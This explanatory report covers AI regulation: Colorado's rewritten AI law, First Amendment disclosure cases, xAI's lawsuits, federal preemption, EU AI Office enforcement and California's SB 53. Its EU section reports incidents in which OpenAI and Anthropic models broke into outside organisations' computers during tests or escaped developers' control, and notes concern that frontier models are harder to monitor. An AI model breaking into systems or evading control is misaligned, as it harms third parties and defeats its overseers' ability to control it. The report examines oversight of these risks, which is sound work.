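A developer that discovered its program had probably caused discrimination had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every landlord it knew to be using the program. Landlords also had to report discrimination they discovered. The weakness of this duty was that a company that rarely tested its software was unlikely to discover discrimination. But the attorney general could also demand the developer's documents and the landlord's assessments, and could have compared the two.

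### From postponement to replacement

Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 law despite "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Attempts to amend it failed in 2025, and a special session that year only delayed the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Cost was one of the main concerns. Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect* reports estimates that the law would cost the state government alone $2.5 million to $6 million a year.

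Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the 2024 law's new start date of 30 June. Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset* (2026) concludes that the 2024 law will therefore never take effect. But the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) does not repeal that law until 1 January 2027, so on a literal reading the old duties have applied since 30 June. This matters little in practice, because only the attorney general can enforce them, and he said he would not, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

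| | 2024 law | From 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No separate duty; ordinary discrimination law still applies |
| Developer's documents for the deployer | Uses, limits, summary of training data, how the developer tested for accuracy and bias | Uses, limits, categories of training data, instructions, notice of important updates; nothing on tests |
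| Impact assessment | Every year and after major changes | None |
| Public statement about systems | Developers and deployers | None |
| Notice before the decision | Sent directly to the person where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
| After an adverse decision | Principal reasons, the system's contribution, types and sources of data | Within 30 days: the decision, the system's role, and how to request its name and the types and sources of data |
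| Correction and review | Correction of data; appeal to a human if technically feasible | Correction of data; human review if "commercially reasonable" |
| Reports to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovering discrimination | None |
| Records | Impact assessments, for three years after last use | Proof of compliance, for three years |

The new law still reaches further than New York City's. It covers software whose output is more than a minimal factor in a decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. An employer that gives interviews more weight than the software's ranking can avoid an audit in New York, but in Colorado it will have to notify applicants. However, the law excludes tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review. An employer could have a language model summarise every CV, and a summary that opens with a five-year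 career gap may influence a recruiter as much as a low score.

### A refusal without reasons

The rewrite cost individuals most in what they learn after a refusal. Suppose the rental program gives someone 41 out of 100, mainly because of two late rent payments. Under the 2024 law, the landlord would have had to mention those payments. A letter that follows only the wording of the new statute could leave them out:

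> We have refused your application for 12 Elm Street. Our software scored your application and an employee considered the score. You can ask us for the name of the software and the types and sources of data it used, ask us to correct wrong data, or ask for a person to review the decision.

If the late payments belong to a previous tenant with the same name, the applicant would have to request the data to find the mistake. By then the landlord may have let the flat to someone else.

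The attorney general's office may use its rules, which it must adopt by 1 January, to restore the requirement to give reasons. Its draft, published in August as the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require deployers to give specific principal reasons and to disclose any score that was among them. Citing "internal standards or policies" would not be enough. Under the draft, the landlord would have to disclose the score of 41 and the late payments behind it.

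The office issued a revised draft on 6 October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argues for the US Chamber of Commerce that several provisions still go beyond the statute. That objection has some force against a rule on reasons, since the legislature had removed them from the text. But the legislature also told the attorney general to ensure that people receive "meaningful and understandable information" about decisions, and it is hard to see how a letter without reasons could provide that.

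### One enforcer with little time

The attorney general will enforce the rules under Colorado's consumer protection law, which counts each affected consumer as a separate violation. The maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, so an employer that failed to write to 500 rejected applicants could owe up to $10 million, far more than in New York.

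Before taking enforcement action, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation, if he thinks correction is possible. An employer that had not sent the required letters could wait until the attorney general noticed, send them then, and pay nothing. The attorney general can skip this step only if he can show that the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The 60-day rule expires in 2030.

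The attorney general will also have few people to look for violations. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the law in the 2026–27 budget year, assuming it would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee, or about two days' work a week. Without the old reports and public statements, the department will depend heavily on complaints, as New York's agency did. Individuals can't sue under the law. From 2028, however, the attorney general must report every year how many cases he has brought and how many companies failed to correct violations in time, so legislators won't need a special audit to see whether he is enforcing the law.

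Enforcement may not begin in January. xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to block the 2024 law. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) reports that the attorney general agreed not to enforce that law or any replacement until the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked* describes a court order that lets xAI file that request up to 28 days after the state adopts its final rules. If the state adopts them at the end of December, xAI could file in late January, and the court would rule after that.

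The attorney general's office has also told companies that it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adapt. Crenshaw objects that this promise is not binding and wants the rules to apply no earlier than twelve months after publication.

### When a state may compel a company to speak

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, so companies can use it to challenge disclosure laws. The outcome depends largely on which of three tests a court applies.

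The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer whose advertisement did not tell clients that they might owe court costs if they lost. Under this test, a state may require a business to give "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it offers if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and is not unduly burdensome. Under the intermediate test, which courts apply to most other rules on commercial speech, the state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. Strict scrutiny, the hardest test, requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, and few laws pass it.

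Suppose a law required a lender to tell a rejected applicant, "Our software scored you 540 and we refuse anyone below 600." That law should pass the lenient test, because the statement contains only facts about the lender's own decision. A law requiring the lender to publish its opinion on whether the software is fair would be much harder to defend, because people disagree about what fairness means.

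California lost a case over this distinction in 2024. A state law, AB 587, required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. Musk's company X Corp. sued, and California argued that the law required only facts about a product. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that a company's definition of hate speech is an opinion on a contested subject. It applied strict scrutiny and found that this part of the law was probably unconstitutional. The judges suggested that California could have asked companies whether they moderated certain categories without making them define them.

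The ruling does not bind courts in Colorado, which is in a different circuit, but judges there may find it persuasive. The 2024 law required companies to publish statements on how they managed "algorithmic discrimination". This was probably the disclosure duty most vulnerable to challenge, since a company could argue that using the term meant taking a side in a political dispute. The new law does not require such statements. The notices it does require concern the company's own software and decisions, and should be easier to defend.

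### xAI's case against California

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data covering twelve topics, such as whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information. xAI sued three days before the law took effect, arguing that it violated the First Amendment and that xAI's datasets were trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025).

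A federal district judge refused to block California's AI training data law on 4 March 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that the judge treated the summary as commercial speech and applied the intermediate test. xAI came closest to winning on its free-speech argument. The decision suggests that a disclosure law can survive a stricter test than the lenient one if it requires companies to disclose facts. But the ruling was preliminary, and the judge decided only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win.

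xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit in a brief that called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California answered in July that information to help consumers choose between AI models is "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). The Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the institute's own brief, which argues that transparency laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. Free-speech advocates are thus not all on xAI's side. The appeal was still at the briefing stage in late July, and the district judge's refusal leaves AB 2013 in force while it continues.

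The trade-secret argument against AB 2013 is stronger than the Austrian credit agency's was, because the agency could show its method to a court or regulator in confidence, while AB 2013 requires a public summary. But a high-level summary reveals much less than a scoring formula. A developer can disclose that its data include copyrighted books without listing the books or explaining how it filtered them.

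### Federal preemption

Valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle US lawyers call preemption. A president cannot preempt state law by order alone, so Donald Trump's December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states and told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws by 11 March 2026. Colorado's was the only state law the order named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

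The Justice Department joined xAI's Colorado case on 24 April. This appears to have been the government's first attempt since the order to have a court strike down a state AI law, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. The Justice Department argued that Colorado violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintended differences between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The rewrite three weeks later removed both provisions, so little of this argument still applies, and it was never mainly about disclosure. The Federal Trade Commission still thought Colorado had not narrowed its law enough, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

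Congress could preempt state laws much more effectively. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, as quoted in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. In return, it would require large frontier developers to write and carry out risk plans before releasing new models and to report critical safety incidents to a federal centre, which would receive $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

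The federal draft would override California's law on frontier developers. It might also override AB 2013, since a court could well decide that a rule about training data regulates development. Colorado's notice requirements would probably survive because they concern how companies use AI on people. The requirement that developers give documents to deployers is harder to classify. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports opposition to the draft from industry, civil society and labour groups.

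### A patchwork or nothing

Companies have a legitimate complaint about differing state laws. New York City, Colorado and Connecticut each use a different test for whether the law covers an employer's ranking software. California's regulations on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's but have "vastly different thresholds" (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A small employer may pay almost as much for legal advice on these differences as a large one. Nobody knows the total cost, and Crenshaw complains that Colorado has published no estimate for its rules.

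Supporters of state laws can answer that often no federal duty would replace them. No general federal law entitles rejected job applicants to know that software scored them, and the Great American AI Act would not change that. Its disclosure duties concern frontier developers and, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, mass layoffs linked to AI. If Congress barred state rules on hiring software without writing its own, employers would save money mainly because they would tell applicants less.

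Credit is an exception, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has for decades required lenders across the country to give refused applicants specific reasons. A lender cannot just cite its internal standards. Colorado's August draft uses almost the same wording, and the new Colorado law lets a lender use its federal notice to meet the state requirement if that notice contains everything the state requires. Congress could extend the federal duty to hiring and housing, which would give companies a single rule and give applicants in every state the right to reasons that Colorado's legislators removed.

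## The EU AI Office and the makers of general-purpose models

xAI went to court rather than summarise its training data for Californians. The EU has required a similar summary since 2 August 2025 from every company that puts a new general-purpose model on its market, along with documents that only officials or business customers see. The European Commission enforces these duties itself, through its AI Office, so they don't depend on 27 governments finding the staff. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and the postponement of the high-risk rules left that date alone.

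### What the maker of a model has to write down

Article 53 of the AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build products on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Annexes XI and XII set the minimum contents of the technical documentation and the information for those companies.

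| Subject | For the AI Office, on request | For companies that build on the model | For the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intended tasks, acceptable uses, licence | The same | Nothing |
| Design | Architecture, number of parameters, training methods, reasons for the main choices | Architecture, number of parameters, how to connect the model to other software | Nothing |
| Training data | Type, origin, amount, how the company obtained and selected it, checks for bias | Type, origin, how the company prepared it | A summary |
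| Computation and energy used | Both | Nothing | Nothing |
| Tests | Methods and results | Enough to understand what the model can and cannot do | Nothing |

Suppose CandidateRank, the fictional hiring program, runs on another company's language model. CandidateRank's developer has to warn employers about the program's limits, some of which come from the language model. The model's maker must give the developer a good understanding of the model's limits but doesn't have to hand over its test results. If the model misreads CVs by people writing in a second language and its maker never mentions this, the developer will have to find out by testing.

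Companies that release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its parameters and architecture public are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

Article 55 adds duties for models that pose systemic risk. Their makers must test the models, including by deliberately attacking them; assess and reduce the risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; and protect the models and the hardware they run on. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists dangers including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control. A company must also notify the Commission once it knows it is developing such a model, and describe in its technical documentation how it tested the model against attack.

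### The training-content summary

The Commission published a template for the public summary in July 2025. Companies name the large public datasets they used and state whether they licensed data or trained on their own users' data. For text and images copied from the web, they list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken, though smaller companies can list fewer.

A company that copied from two million domains would therefore name 200,000 of them. A local newspaper not on the list could not tell from the summary whether the company had trained the model on its articles. The list would still show the newspaper's lawyers which kinds of site the company had relied on, which is more than most companies had volunteered.

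Anyone can easily see whether a company has published a summary, so this duty avoids part of the problem that defeated investigators in New York. Even so, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that many companies had given only sketchy information or none by August 2026. The duty had been binding for the preceding year, but during that time the Commission could not fine anyone for breaching it. Some companies may have been lawfully entitled not to publish a summary yet, because models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can use its enforcement powers on those older models only from then, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

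As with CandidateRank's technical file, an omission from a published summary, such as a collection of pirated books, would be hard to discover without the company's internal records or an employee willing to talk.

### How the Code of Practice turns duties into forms

The Act requires companies to describe their training methods and reduce systemic risks but does not specify how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, provides the details. It is voluntary and has three chapters.

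The transparency chapter puts the contents of Annexes XI and XII into one Model Documentation Form and marks who is entitled to each entry. This makes omissions easier to find, because an official is more likely to notice a blank box than a gap in 80 pages of prose. Under the copyright chapter, companies commit to respect website owners' technical signals that others may not use their content, and to name a contact for complaints.

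Under the safety and security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, a company writes two documents. In a safety framework, it explains how it will assess risks, what level of risk it would accept and who is responsible for the decision. It then writes a report on each model before release, covering the tests, results, safeguards and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The company sends both documents to the AI Office but has to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so outsiders may see very little.

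*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories, and Meta as the most prominent company not to sign. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it avoided the Code's commitments on transparency and copyright.

A company that doesn't sign the Code has the same legal duties as one that does, but must show in its own way that it meets them. In its guidelines, the Commission promises signatories more trust, and Christoph notes that non-signatories can expect more frequent and more detailed requests for information. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Unlike following a harmonised standard, signing doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance, so the AI Office can still fault a signatory's documents.

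This gives companies a modest reason to sign. Meta already employs many lawyers, so it may find answering extra questions less burdensome than committing to the Code's copyright rules.

### What companies disclose without compulsion

Researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index by asking 100 yes-or-no questions about what each company has published on its flagship model. The questions cover the data, labour and computation used to build the model, the model itself, and how people use it after release. A company gets one point for each item it discloses adequately.

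In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 40 points, down from 58 in 2024. The average fell partly because the questions were harder and the researchers added companies they had not assessed before, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Companies disclosed least about training data, computation, and the use and effects of released models. The EU's rules require them to disclose the first two, but the details go mainly to officials. Annex XI does not require companies to report how many people use a model or how it affects them.

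IBM scored 95 on the index, the large frontier developers scored in the middle, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. IBM's result makes it hard to argue that disclosure on this scale is commercially impossible. However, IBM sells mostly to businesses, whose lawyers ask about training data, and it has less to lose by revealing how it trains its models than a company competing to build the most capable one. The index measures disclosure and doesn't test whether the companies' statements are true.

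### From technical dialogue to recall

The AI Office normally begins with technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discuss a company's tests and safeguards and ask for improvements. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where they are not enough. Dialogue is quick, and engineers may speak more freely when no lawyer is drafting the answer. But a company can decline to answer, and the Act's fines for misleading information apply to answers to formal requests.

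Under Article 91, the AI Office can formally request the technical documentation, the model report or anything else it needs to assess compliance, and it sets a deadline. According to Euractiv, if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company for not responding.

Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself if the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its Scientific Panel of outside experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The Commission can ask for the source code, the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), the computers that host it, and the means to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. It can demand as much access as the company's own employees have, and it can make the company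 switch off logging so that the company cannot see what the inspectors test.

Before these powers began, EU institutions relied on companies to give them access to models voluntarily. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission a model while Anthropic was under pressure to give EU institutions access to its Claude Mythos model. By 10 September 2026, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing models from both companies, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

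The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It must consider whether they have had contracts with the company, or with any other provider, in at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible but may be awkward to apply, because people who know how to test frontier models often learned by working for the companies that make them.

In its *Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements on GPAI Model Evaluations* (2026), the industry association CCIA Europe asked for the draft procedure to include stronger rights of defence and better protection of models. The security concern is reasonable, since anyone who stole the weights from an inspector would have the whole model. The final regulation requires experts to maintain security protocols and lets companies object to an expert. It also allows inspectors to work on the company's own computers,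 which could reduce the risk further.

Article 93 lets the Commission order a company to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can first open a structured dialogue. If the company offers adequate commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action. The implementing regulation also allows interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before any proceedings for a fine begin. The Commission can use them if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests, at first sight, that the company has broken the Act.

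A recall works best on a model that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can switch it off for European customers the same day. If the company has published the weights, people will already have copies that neither the company nor the Commission can take back, so the AI Office has to act before release.

### The price of refusing to answer

Under Article 101 the Commission can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Christoph gives a lower ceiling, 1% or €7.5 million, for companies that refuse information or access. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the two percentages come to:

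3% × €100 billion = €3 billion

1% × €100 billion = €1 billion

The lower figure appears to be a mistake. Article 101 sets the same 3% ceiling for breaking the rules, withholding information, giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model and disobeying an order. Cornelißen also lists false answers and refused access as grounds for fines under that article. The 1% ceiling comes from Article 99, which covers companies that mislead national authorities, for example about a high-risk system. The €100 billion company could therefore be fined up to €1 billion for misleading the authority that checks its hiring software and up to €3 billion for misleading the AI Office about its language model.

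The higher ceiling on fines makes refusing to answer a greater financial risk. Suppose an honest answer about training data would expose a company to €2 billion in copyright claims. If the maximum fine for refusing were €1 billion, the company could save money by refusing, even if the Commission were certain to impose the maximum. With a ceiling of €3 billion, the company cannot count on that saving. However, the Commission must keep fines proportionate, and it would probably fine a first refusal far less than the maximum.

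Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The company can see the documents cited against it, and its outside lawyers can usually see the rest of the file without redactions. The CJEU can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to act, and each formal step, including a request for information, restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years. For a breach that ended on 1 September 2026, the Commission could still impose a fine in the summer of 2036, when the model would be long out of use.

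### Who received the first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, 22 days after its powers began. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" and that makers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

Press accounts differ on who received what, partly because the Commission at first named no companies. Its own statements give the following sequence.

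| 2026 | What the Commission disclosed |
|---|---|
| 26 August | Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirms safety questions to some makers of "the most advanced" models, and copyright questions to more than 30 companies |
| 1 September | The Commission confirms requests to more than 30 companies without naming them |
| 9 October | Virkkunen tells the Scientific Panel that the first requests went to makers of the most advanced models around the world |
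| 12 October (published) | Virkkunen confirms that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies received requests |
| November | A spokesperson describes further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents |
| 4 December (published) | A spokesperson confirms that both companies have replied and that the Commission is assessing the replies |

The figure of more than 30 companies therefore refers to recipients of the copyright questions, or of both sets combined. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* gives it as the total number of companies that received requests. The Commission has not published how many of them also received the safety questions. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the recipients are in the US, Europe and Asia.

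OpenAI and Anthropic received formal requests, as Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports from Virkkunen's interview. They were probably not in the August round. Virkkunen said in August that the Commission had not sent the safety questions to every company because it was already in close dialogue with some, and Cornelißen relays a report that the requests went mainly to companies without such contact. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that the requests to the two companies came in October.

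The AI Office sent the copyright questions to companies that had not published a training-content summary or had not answered informal enquiries. This was a good place to start, because the Office could check whether a summary had been published by looking at a website. It also asked about safety: how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor use after release. Those answers will take longer to judge.

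In July, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' computers during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, which it judged insufficient. The Office then used its formal power. The Commission intended this sequence, but by Stanciuc's dating the formal questions came more than two months after the disclosures. The August recipients, most of which had no comparable incident on record, had to answer sooner. Trying dialogue first can therefore leave the companies with the most urgent problems answering informally for longest.

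The November questions covered the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices in response. According to Uuk, the Commission also wanted to know about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

By 6 December the Commission had not fined any maker of a general-purpose model. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic, so it had not ordered either company to open a model for evaluation or change its practices. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings against both could begin in December or January. A possible obstacle, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), is that the Act may not cover models that escape during internal testing.

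### Other sources of information

The AI Office runs a secure channel for whistleblowers who work with AI developers, which could expose omissions in companies' answers to its requests for information. For example, an engineer who knew of unreported safety tests could tell the Office what to ask for.

Companies that build on general-purpose models have a separate channel for reporting the makers of those models. CandidateRank's developer could use it if the maker of its language model refused to explain the model's limits. The developer might hesitate to report a supplier it depends on, but the AI Office promises confidentiality.

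The European Commission describes the public complaint tool as covering developers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot built by the company that made the underlying model. That description does not clearly cover complaints about the models themselves, such as a novelist's suspicion that a model's training summary omits pirated books.

### Forty specialists

In a parliamentary reply before the powers began, Virkkunen said the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, and that most of those had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The office has far more expertise than New York or Colorado can call on, but little compared with the companies it supervises, any of which can assign more engineers to a single model.

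In a report cited by Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the size of the safety unit. Pour Demain campaigns for strict enforcement, so its figure may be too high. But the office's workload has grown since legislators settled its original tasks, because the Digital Omnibus also made it responsible for supervising AI systems that companies build on their own models and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

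Outside experts fill part of the shortfall. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 members, who serve for 24 months and mostly work in academia. They include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and several people who test frontier models professionally. The Commission can appoint panel members as evaluators without a public call, which would save weeks in urgent cases. The Commission convened a special meeting on 9 October to discuss models that had escaped their developers' control. But the members have other jobs, and some may have had contracts with AI companies too recently to be eligible to inspect them.

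Forty specialists can read safety frameworks and notice when a company's model report conflicts with its answers. For most companies that may be enough. Repeating a company's tests is much more work, because some take teams weeks and need secure computers to run the model. In an open letter to EU leaders in November, Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA objected that the most demanding duties still depend on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computation and test results, according to Uuk.

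More staff would help most if the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. It would then have to defend its findings against two companies with large legal teams, and the specialists who understand the incidents would also have to read the replies from the other companies.

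## State laws for frontier developers: California, New York and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, lets the developers of the most capable models write their own safety rules and then holds them to those rules. The state needs fewer specialists for this than the EU's AI Office does, because nobody in government has to decide how a company should test a model. New York and Illinois have similar laws that take effect in 2027.

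SB 53 was Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt to regulate frontier developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first in 2024. That bill would have required audits, prohibited the release of some models and created a regulatory board, according to Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026). After the veto, Newsom convened the experts who wrote *The California Report*, and SB 53 puts much of their advice into law.

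### What California requires

The law applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning, so a company that used 8 × 10^25 operations to train the original model and 3 × 10^25 to fine-tune it would cross the threshold, at 1.1 × 10^26. "Large frontier developers", which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, have more duties. The table follows the statute as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

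| Document | Who must provide it | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | The public | At all times, with a review every year |
| Basic report on a model: intended uses, restrictions, languages, contact details | All frontier developers | The public | By the day of release |
| Summary of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large frontier developers | The public | By the day of release |
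| Summary of risks from using models inside the company | Large frontier developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including which capabilities it considers dangerous, what safeguards it applies to models that have them, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects model weights from theft. These subjects all concern "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological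 or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The definition excludes other large-scale harms, such as a hiring program wrongly rejecting a million people.

Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. They must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later check whether the redactions were justified.

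Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large frontier developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents can report a substantial danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. An engineer dismissed after making such a report must show that it contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on any investigation. A salesperson who learns of the same danger lacks this protection, though an older California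 law protects employees in general when they report violations. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which can reach $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue. The EU's ceiling of 3% would be $600 million for the same company. The penalties in SB 53 apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones must also report incidents, but the statute sets no fine for failing to do so.

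### Companies write the rules they must follow

SB 53 requires a company to comply with its framework once it has published it, so promises that used to be voluntary become legally binding. The law doesn't prescribe any particular test or set a maximum level of risk.

The main advantage is flexibility. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that usually favours light regulation, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* similarly argues that disclosure leaves companies room to experiment. A statute that named specific tests in 2025 might now require tests that every new model passes. The approach also suits a state with few AI specialists, because a lawyer who could not design a test for hacking ability can still establish that a company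 promised to run one and did not.

The weakness is that a company can protect itself by promising little. Here are two invented commitments:

> We apply appropriate safeguards before releasing models with advanced hacking abilities.

> If a model completes three of our ten hacking exercises without help, we do not release it until outside testers have spent 200 hours trying to bypass its safeguards.

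If both companies release a model after 20 hours of outside testing, the second has broken the law, but the first, which was no more careful, can argue that 20 hours was appropriate. Customers and journalists may prefer the precise framework, which gives companies some reason to write one. But companies had that reason before SB 53, and the law adds a reason to be vague.

The legislature could correct this without choosing the tests itself. It could require every framework to name at least one measurable result for each type of catastrophic risk, and to state what the company will do when a model reaches it. Each company would still pick its own numbers, and outsiders could compare them with its competitors' numbers.

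A company can also lower its own standard. If it makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. On a literal reading, the second company could raise its limit from three exercises to six on 1 March, release the model on 2 March and tell the public about the change on 31 March. Requiring publication before the change takes effect would prevent this.

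Stanford Law School's analysis argues that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions" and does not verify compliance. That is slightly unfair, since companies must also summarise the results of their risk assessments, and the attorney general can sue over a false summary. But the statute does not require anyone outside the company to check the results, and it gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect the tests.

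### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation of a breach came about six weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, meaning that it might facilitate significant cyber harm. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards the framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

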